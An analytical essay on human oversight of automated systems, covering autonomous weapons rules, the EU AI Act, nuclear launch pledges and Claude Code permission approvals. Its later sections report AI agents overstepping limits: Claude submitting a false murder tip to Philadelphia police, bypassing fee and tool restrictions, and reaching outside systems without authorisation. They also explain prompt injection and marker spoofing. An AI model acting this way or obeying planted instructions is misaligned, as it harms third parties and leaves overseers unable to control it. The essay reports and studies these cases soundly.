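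The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and any that target people. The second ban has a practical reason as well as ethical ones. Unlike a tank, which remains a military objective whatever its crew intends, a soldier who surrenders or collapses wounded is no longer a lawful target, and a target profile written in advance may not reflect the change.

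For other autonomous weapons, the Red Cross recommends upstream limits like those in the valley. Forces would use these weapons only against objects that are military by nature, only where there are no civilians, and with limits on the time, area and number of attacks. The Red Cross also wants a supervisor who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time. DiNapoli notes that the Red Cross doubts whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control while the weapon is selecting its targets. The refugees on the valley road support this doubt.

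States have been negotiating at the UN in Geneva through a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The group's chair maintains a draft called the "rolling text". The 2025 versions cover weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human user intervening in those tasks, and call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the term the United States prefers, with "control", which most other delegations prefer. Limits on targets, duration, area and scale, which the group had already endorsed in its 2023 report, are among the ways to provide it. The draft does not require a person to approve every attack.

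The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the group's work with several national and allied standards. In September 2025, 42 states told the group in a joint statement that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiating a binding agreement. But the group works by consensus, so a few governments can block a text that most others accept. The group had until the treaty's 2026 review conference to finish.

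The allies use different terms for human control. The Cove quotes a British defence policy that calls for "appropriate human oversight", wider British doctrine that commits to "meaningful human control", and NATO principles that require "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These phrases imply that some kinds of human involvement are inappropriate, but they don't specify which.

### Article 14

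Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, is more specific than any of these texts about what a person needs to oversee a system, although the Act does not apply to systems solely for military use. The article requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

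The bank employee who signs refusals that her software recommends is a good test. Under Article 14, the software's maker has to make it possible for her to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
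- stop the system safely

Another article requires the bank itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The bank could not comply by assigning a trainee and telling her to agree with the computer.

Still, most of these provisions give the employee abilities without obliging her to use them. She might understand automation bias and still approve 400 refusals in a morning. The article also sets no minimum time for each case, although a regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a decision "effectively" in ten seconds. A stop button would help her little, because a wrongly refused loan does not look like an emergency.

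Article 14 requires approval only when a system identifies someone remotely by biometric data, such as their face. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the law can make exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate verification is important because people working together can reinforce one another's mistakes, as the Patriot operators did.

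These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them until December 2027.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments rarely promise explicitly to keep a human in the loop, but the United States has done so for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In October 2024, a White House framework barred agencies from using AI to remove that human. The ban allowed no waivers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. In Lima the next month, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

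The phrase suits a nuclear launch because the action, the person and the period are all clear. In the United States, only the president may order a launch, and the order must come before any missile leaves. If nobody decides, nothing happens, and wrongly failing to launch is nearly always less harmful than wrongly launching. The decision is also too rare for approval to become a habit. No leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, whereas an officer reviewing targets may approve dozens in a shift.

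The fear that a surprise attack would kill everyone able to order retaliation has given some states a reason to automate it. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leaders died, though by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to act. Submarines that can survive an attack reduce this fear, because their crews can wait for orders.

The phrase "human in the loop" is less helpful when applied to "informing" a president's decision. Early warning involves satellites, radars, software and many analysts, and a human could be present at every stage while software filtered the signals they saw. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false warning would be fully in the loop for the launch and could still start a nuclear war by mistake. Petrov's judgement in 1983 mattered because he questioned the warning before it reached Soviet leaders.

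The 2024 ban has probably lapsed. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) explains that the ban was part of a framework issued alongside National Security Memorandum 25. The June memorandum rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes Memorandum 25 as outdated and a burden on the adoption of AI. The June memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, although its classified annex might.

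It is still American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. Congress declared this in the defence act for 2025, and a presidential memorandum cannot repeal an act of Congress. But the declaration carries no penalty, and it doesn't cover the use of AI to inform those decisions. The Lima statement was a political commitment between two presidents, one of whom has left office, and neither government can enforce it against the other. The strongest written promise of a human in the loop therefore lasted less than two years, and it seems to have ended as a side effect of a memorandum about buying and using AI.

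### Meaningful human control

Critics of the loop have proposed a standard, "meaningful human control", that depends on the quality of a person's involvement. DiNapoli traces its use as a principle for international rules to a paper that the British campaign group Article 36 presented to a UN meeting in 2014. States have not agreed on what the term means. DiNapoli compares four proposals, from Article 36, the Red Cross, the think tank CNAS and Sharkey's committee on robot arms control.

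| Proposal | What people must know | What people must do or be able to do | What the weapon must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey's committee, 2014 | The full situation in the target area, including changes since planning | Think actively about the target, with enough time, and quickly suspend or abort the attack | No separate condition |
| CNAS, 2015 | Enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the attack is lawful | Make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons | Its makers have designed and tested it for effective control, and its operators have proper training |
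| Article 36, 2016 | Accurate facts about the aim, the technology and the context | Judge and act in time, with a chance to intervene, and answer for the result | Predictable, reliable and transparent |
| Red Cross, 2017 | Enough about the weapon, its surroundings and how they interact | Supervise and intervene | Predictable, with limits on its tasks, targets, surroundings, time and movement |

The CNAS version is the only one that doesn't require an ability to intervene. DiNapoli prefers it in this respect because he thinks the others conflict with what states already do, and he cites a count of at least 30 countries with automated defensive weapons. Missiles that nobody can recall after launch are better evidence for his point. Armies have used them for decades, and few people think that a pilot who carefully chose the target had no meaningful control over the attack. Automated defensive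 weapons are a less clear case, because a Phalanx crew may be unable to stop a particular burst but can switch off the gun, which might satisfy the Red Cross.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a theoretical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted it from work on free will, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. They set two conditions:

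- **Tracking:** the whole system, including its people and its machines, responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to be in the loop. The commander would have meaningful control of her drone even while asleep if it reliably spared everything she had good reason to spare, and if she understood it and accepted responsibility for it.

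The Tornado shootdown shows that a system can fail the tracking condition even if it may meet the tracing condition. The aircraft was friendly and coming in to land, which was an excellent reason not to fire, but neither the computer nor the crew responded to that reason. Some people knew from earlier tests that the software could misclassify aircraft, so they were arguably in a position to understand the danger. However, they were not the people who had a minute to decide whether to fire.

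Tracking is a very demanding condition, and it is hard to know whether a system meets it. A test can show that a drone spares ambulances, but not that it would respond to every reason that might matter in a war. People also disagree about which reasons are relevant, and a general, a conscript and a villager might each list different ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a better account of what control is than of how an inspector would recognise it.

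### DiNapoli's case for dropping the loop

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop using "the loop" to assess AI and instead require meaningful human control over how forces develop, select and attack targets. Two of his four objections to the loop are familiar. Whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws its boundary, and a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on counts as in the loop just as much as one who thinks before pressing it.

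His third objection is that the loop directs attention to the operator and away from the system's designers. In August 2017, the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Steering control had passed accidentally from one touch-screen station to another, and the confused crew turned into the tanker's path. The Navy blamed the crew for complacency and over-confidence and charged the captain with homicide. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen system had made the crew's errors more likely. Nobody who developed the system is known to have faced consequences.

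The case is a good warning about blame, but it doesn't show that people must give up the phrase, since the safety investigators examined the design without doing so.

DiNapoli's last objection, like Chapa's, is that the loop starts with the machine. He argues that war is something humans do and that the machine ought to be their tool.

In place of the loop, he proposes a baseline test, under which control is generally meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape [the system's] outcomes". The human must be able to do both. An officer who can refuse a target but has no idea how the software found it does not meet the test, and neither does an analyst who sees exactly what is going wrong but has no authority to change it.

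How much someone must understand about a machine depends on their job. A soldier can fire a mortar without knowing Newton's laws, but no army would issue a mortar whose designers did not know how it worked. DiNapoli imagines an analyst who asks an AI program for ten priority targets. She controls what she asks for, but he thinks her control is an illusion if the program's developers don't understand how it produces the list. He accepts that extensive testing can provide understanding even if nobody can trace the program's inner workings, much as Kepler described how the planets move long before Newton explained why.

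People can exercise this control by designing and testing a system, operating it, and supervising it. If they do less of one, they must do more of another. DiNapoli compares this to a father walking in a park with his four-year-old and a neighbour's. He has taught his own child to stop at the road, so a word is enough, but he may need to hold the hand of the neighbour's child, whom he has not taught.

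A supervisor need not control every result. DiNapoli writes that someone making popcorn in a microwave can't control each kernel but can stop the oven when the popcorn starts to burn. By the same reasoning, a person in charge of a swarm of drones might correct it after seeing that some of them had attacked the wrong things. The comparison somewhat understates the stakes, because a few burnt kernels matter little, while a swarm's first mistakes can kill people. Correcting the swarm after those mistakes can limit further ones but can't prevent the first.

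The test also helps assign responsibility. If a commander tells a drone to attack a man in a blue hat and several men in the area are wearing one, the people who gave the instruction are mainly at fault. If the drone confuses blue with yellow, the designers and testers may be at fault. If the drone could never tell colours apart and nobody told the commander, those who trained its operators may be to blame.

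DiNapoli answers the objection that people can't keep up with all the data a machine processes by saying that a conductor doesn't have to play every instrument. That is true, but a conductor can hear a wrong note. The officer with three addresses had no similar way to notice a mistake, and it seems that whoever approved the school at Minab didn't either.

The Minab strike reveals a problem with the test. DiNapoli lets different people understand different parts of a system, which is sensible, since nobody understands all of it. But an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, and other people had the power to remove it from the target list, so between them they had both understanding and influence. The United States therefore had meaningful control over the strike if the test lets an organisation combine people's abilities, but hardly any large system would pass if one person must have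 both. The test should probably also require that what one person understands reaches the person who can act on it in time.

DiNapoli does not base his case for human involvement on the law, because he expects machines to become good at applying it. He imagines an armed drone following a group of fighters through a city. It waits until they turn into a quieter street, then fires, killing them and several civilians. The attack may be lawful, but one block further on there would have been no civilians, and a human might have waited. The example is moving, but a commander could address the problem in advance by telling the drone to wait whenever a safer shot is likely. It is better evidence that laws are incomplete instructions than that a person must be present for each shot.

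### What the loop still has going for it

Brian Cox, a legal scholar whom DiNapoli cites, complains that "meaningful human control" is too imprecise. DiNapoli accepts and defends this vagueness. The laws of war already require armies to take "all feasible precautions", and states have worked out what that means through practice. Civil courts likewise ask what a "reasonable person" would have done, without listing everything reasonable people do.

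This answer works better in court than in war. Judges have made "reasonable" a usable standard by applying it to many accidents, in public, with evidence from both sides. Few targeting decisions come before a judge, and the Pentagon had still not published its findings on Minab nine months after the strike. A vague standard may never become clearer if the organisation that has to meet it also keeps the records and decides whether it has complied.

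Upstream control has a similar difficulty. A commander under pressure has reasons to choose a larger area, a longer time and a broader class of targets, and each change can look small. The phrase "human control through limits on target, area and duration" would be true of every row in the valley table. A rule would need to set numerical limits, or at least require someone other than the commander to approve the limits.

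A required approval is much easier to check than the approver's understanding of the target. An inspector can test whether a gun will fire without a command and check the records to see whether anyone gave one. Finding out what that person understood takes a long investigation. Lawmakers often prefer a crude rule they can enforce to a better one they can't, which is why drivers have speed limits as well as a duty to drive carefully.

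Lawmakers can do the same here and require both. Inspectors could then use the log of approvals to check more than whether a human was present. Suppose it records what an officer saw, how long she looked and how often she refused. If she approved all 400 targets she was shown, spending 20 seconds on each, an inspector would have good reason to ask how much of the deciding she had done.

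## AI agents that act through software

Claude Code is a program through which Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes and runs software. Until recently, it by default asked the programmers using it for permission before each action. They approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Claude Code is an AI agent, a system built on an AI model that repeatedly reads its situation, chooses a step and carries it out with software tools. Most of an agent's steps can wait for approval. A command to edit a file can wait overnight, for example, so the timing condition that troubled the missile crew is seldom a problem. The difficulty is that after the person approves one command, another will need approval a few seconds later.

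### One bug, many cycles

Suppose an online bookshop charges some customers twice for delivery, and a programmer asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent reads a customer's complaint and searches the shop's code for the word "delivery" (observation). The search returns forty lines from nine files. The model interprets them using its training, the programmer's request and everything earlier in the session (orientation). It picks the most promising file (decision) and issues a command to open it (action). The agent then reads the file's contents, and the cycle starts again.

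Several passes later, the agent runs the shop's tests and finds that one fails when a customer presses the back button. It edits a line and runs the tests again. A simple bug may take a dozen passes, and a hard one may take hundreds.

This is a loop in the engineers' sense as well as Boyd's. Inside the model, interpreting and choosing are as hard to separate as they were in Nvidia's steering network. But the model only produces text. A separate program runs the commands in that text, and it can hold a command until a person approves it.

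The programmer can use this arrangement in several ways.

| What the programmer does | Her position for each command | If she goes to lunch | What she can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each command | In the loop | The agent stops at the next command | Any command she recognises as a mistake |
| Watches and interrupts | On the loop | The agent carries on | Whatever it has not yet done |
| Reviews only the finished work | Out of the loop | The agent carries on and leaves her a proposed fix | The release of the fix to customers |

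In the bottom row, she is out of the loop for the commands but in the loop for releasing the fix. That may be all the control she needs if the agent works on a copy of the code and cannot reach anything else. If it can reach the shop's live database, a bad command could delete customers' orders before she has any finished work to review, and the proposed fix might not show the deletion.

### Approving a plan and approving a step

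The programmer can also ask for a plan before the agent changes anything, so that she can catch a bad idea that no single command would reveal. For example, the agent might propose to refund the extra delivery charge every night instead of preventing it. Each command might look sensible, but she can see from the plan that the approach is wrong.

Approving a plan is a form of upstream control, with the usual weakness that people must foresee what will happen. The agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last, so the person approving the plan doesn't know what the steps will be. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. A plan to "upload the report" would have looked harmless and would not have covered what the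 agent might do if the upload failed.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its requests to take a single step. Anthropic takes the low figure as a sign that many people approve the requests by reflex. That is probably part of the explanation, but the two rates do not measure the same thing. Most single steps open a file or run a test, so a programmer has little reason to refuse them, but she may reject a safe plan because she would rather fix the bug another way.

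### What users do

People approve fewer commands individually as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupt more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. The median was about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes.)

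Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving actions beforehand to monitoring them and stepping in. In effect, users move from being in the loop to being on it. This is plausible, but a programmer who approves each command can object by refusing one. Once she turns approvals off, she objects mainly by interrupting, so she may interrupt more often and still supervise less. Many of the interruptions had little to do with danger. In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

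The agent can also hand control back to a person by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful, but an agent will not ask one when it is wrong but confident.

The same study examined the agents that other companies build on Claude. About 73% of their actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. A Claude model made these classifications, and it had no access to any review outside the traffic it examined.

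The newest figures, published by Anthropic in August, suggest that many users have largely stopped approving commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. As of June, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written standing permissions, most of them broad enough to allow practically any command. Someone with such a rule may still see occasional requests and feel in the loop, even though the riskiest commands no longer need her approval.

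Claude Code users have plenty of time to form habits. A separate Anthropic analysis of about 235,000 people found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

To test whether people notice a dangerous command in a permission request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which looks like automation bias made worse by repetition.

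The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A programmer would probably be more careful if she saw a command to delete her own customer records. But low stakes do not easily explain why people did worse as the session went on.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). People refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so if the check and a person had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

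Anthropic has since made this check, called auto mode, the default for most individual and team users. It lets routine actions proceed and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. For most commands, though, the user is out of the loop unless she chooses to watch.

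Anthropic sells the tool and benefits when people leave it running for longer, so outside tests are particularly valuable. In one, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment suggests they would need to do this much more carefully than the testers did.

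### Instructions hidden in the data

The customer's complaint about delivery charges might include an instruction for any AI that reads it to send the shop's passwords to a web address. The agent has to read the complaint to fix the bug, and it may follow the instruction. This attack is called prompt injection, which the programmer Simon Willison identified in 2022.

Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, explain why prompt injection is hard to prevent. A language model receives a programmer's request, a customer's complaint and the output of its tools as one sequence of text, and nothing in the sequence reliably marks which parts the model should obey. The programmer could put the complaint between special markers and tell the model to ignore any orders inside them, but an attacker can type the closing marker too. Raghavan and Schneier think prompt injection might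 be unsolvable in today's language models.

Raghavan and Schneier find risks at each of Boyd's stages. Attackers can plant false or malicious text for an agent to observe. They can also corrupt its orientation months earlier by planting documents in the model's training data, and manipulate its decisions in the same way. When the agent acts, it may rely on a false description of what a tool does. Boyd wrote of getting inside an opponent's loop, and here the adversary may be supplying the agent's observations. A faster cycle does not help, and it leaves less time for checking. Raghavan and Schneier conclude that an agent can have only two of speed, intelligence and security.

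This is a serious problem for human checkpoints because the corruption can happen before the agent asks a person anything. If the agent reads the complaint first, its plan may include the theft under an innocent description such as "back up the settings". If it reads the complaint after the programmer has approved the plan, it may no longer be following that plan.

Raghavan and Schneier are less convincing about the history. They write that traditional OODA analysis assumes trusted inputs, but Boyd's followers, including Richards, took a great interest in deception, and the essay itself mentions stealth and jamming. The new problem seems to be that an AI agent can mistake false information for an order and take on a different task, whereas a decoy can make a pilot attack the wrong place but cannot change his mission.

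One commenter on the essay objected to its premise that people "can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations", pointing out that shops and hospitals depend on fallible people and still work well enough in many countries. Another suggested controls for each stage, including limits on what an agent may do and records of what it has done.

The bookshop could follow this advice by keeping its passwords off the computer that the agent uses, or by letting the agent contact only a few approved addresses. The planted instruction might still corrupt the agent's orientation, but the agent would either have no passwords to steal or be unable to send them to the attacker. However, an agent cut off from most of the web cannot look up an unfamiliar error message. In Raghavan and Schneier's terms, this restriction gives up some "smart" for "secure".

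More recently, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automated review, although OpenAI had released a newer version of that review by the time the results came out. Without auto mode, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than auto mode's extra check.

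Willison called these "big claims" and wrote that he "would love to believe" them. Caution is justified because the testers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, while a determined attacker could tune them against the current one. Zero successes are also compatible with a small risk. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. With 720 independent attempts, the results would be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4%. But ten attempts at the same scenario are not really independent, and if each of the 72 scenarios counts as only one attempt, the limit is about 4%.

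Given the test results, Raghavan and Schneier seem to have been too pessimistic about how often attacks would succeed. Their explanation of why nobody can guarantee safety still stands, and an attacker who can plant the same text on a million web pages needs only a tiny success rate.

### The Philadelphia tip

Agents can also do harm when nobody is attacking them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

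On 7 October, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about a false homicide tip sent to their unsolved murder website, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had not known about the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, listed as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

Two days later, Anthropic disclosed other cases, in four categories, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Most were examples of what the company calls "persistence",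 in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

Any chance a person had to stop the Philadelphia tip ended when Claude pressed the button to submit the form. Luckily for the police, the tip ended up as spam, but Anthropic's notice didn't reach them until 81 days after the submission. Some of that time may have passed before anyone at the company noticed the tip, and some before the company reported it. Either way, the supervision came far too late to control the submission, and the stop button that Article 14 requires would have been no use by then.

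Approving the plan would not have helped much, because the plan was to invent tasks for pages nobody had seen yet. Approving each step might have helped if the reviewer had checked the website's name, but the testers' record after 50 requests gives little reason to expect that. Defences against prompt injection would have made no difference if the page contained only an ordinary form, as seems likely.

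Upstream limits look much more promising. Anthropic could have used copies of the pages or blocked the agent from submitting anything to a live site. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, adds that Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. But the company notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it does not rely on instructions alone.

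A limit also has to exist outside the agent's instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. People had set a limit before the agent acted but failed to put it in place, and they had also misinformed the agent about its environment.

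These cases were also difficult to find afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which happened in January and came to light only after the gap was discovered in August. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. One person reading a transcript a minute would need about 4,000 working years to read them all, so software did the first scan and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged.

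Monitors that read a model's visible reasoning are also becoming less dependable, because several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Checkpoints at defined thresholds

Military writers have begun to describe agents in similar terms. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that people's role changes as a system becomes more autonomous. At first, the software offers analysis and a person decides. Then the software filters and ranks the options, and the person becomes a supervisor with less time to think. Eventually, people exert most of their influence through design and authorisation, and it becomes harder to say who was responsible for a particular action.

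They also worry that the loop will become "self-referential". If commanders judge the results of an operation through the same systems that recommended it, they may conclude that it worked because the system's picture is consistent. Coding agents can create a mild version of this problem. The agent that fixes the delivery bug may also write the test for the fix. If it has misunderstood the bug, the test may pass anyway, so checking a customer's next bill would be more reliable.

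In the second part of the article, Annett and Giordano propose a model called Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. It includes mandatory human-in-the-loop checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, transparent model outputs and decision logs that people can audit. Autonomy would vary with the mission and the risk.

They base part of their argument on Directive 3000.09, which they say mandates human involvement in all operational uses of AI-based systems. This overstates the directive, which covers only weapons. But their proposal does not depend on this reading, and its central idea suits software agents well.

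In the bookshop, the agent could ask the programmer for approval before any action that changes the live database, sends something outside the company or releases code to customers. Anthropic estimated in February that 0.8% of the actions by agents built on Claude appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a task with 250 steps would have about two such actions. The programmer could consider two requests carefully, but is unlikely to do so for 250.

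A threshold of this kind would have caught the Philadelphia tip if Anthropic had required approval before an agent submitted any form to a live website. A vaguer threshold, such as "actions with serious consequences", might have missed it, because the software would first have had to recognise that this form was unlike the others. Transparent outputs would have made little difference with nobody looking at them. A log could help people find the tip and warn the police, but only after the agent had submitted it.

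Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check similar to these checkpoints. If a model is aggressively probing or escaping a test environment, or has unexpectedly obtained internet access, the check is meant to block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a human. This is stricter than asking for approval, because the agent cannot continue if the human ignores the alert. But the check might not have blocked the Philadelphia tip, because the task involved real web pages and internet access would have been expected.

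Fewer checkpoints alone would not be enough; even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. Each approval request would also need to explain the action's effect, because "Submit this form?" is much easier to approve without thinking than "Tell Philadelphia police that you may know something about a murder?" If the agent writes that explanation, a mistake in its orientation could mislead the person too.
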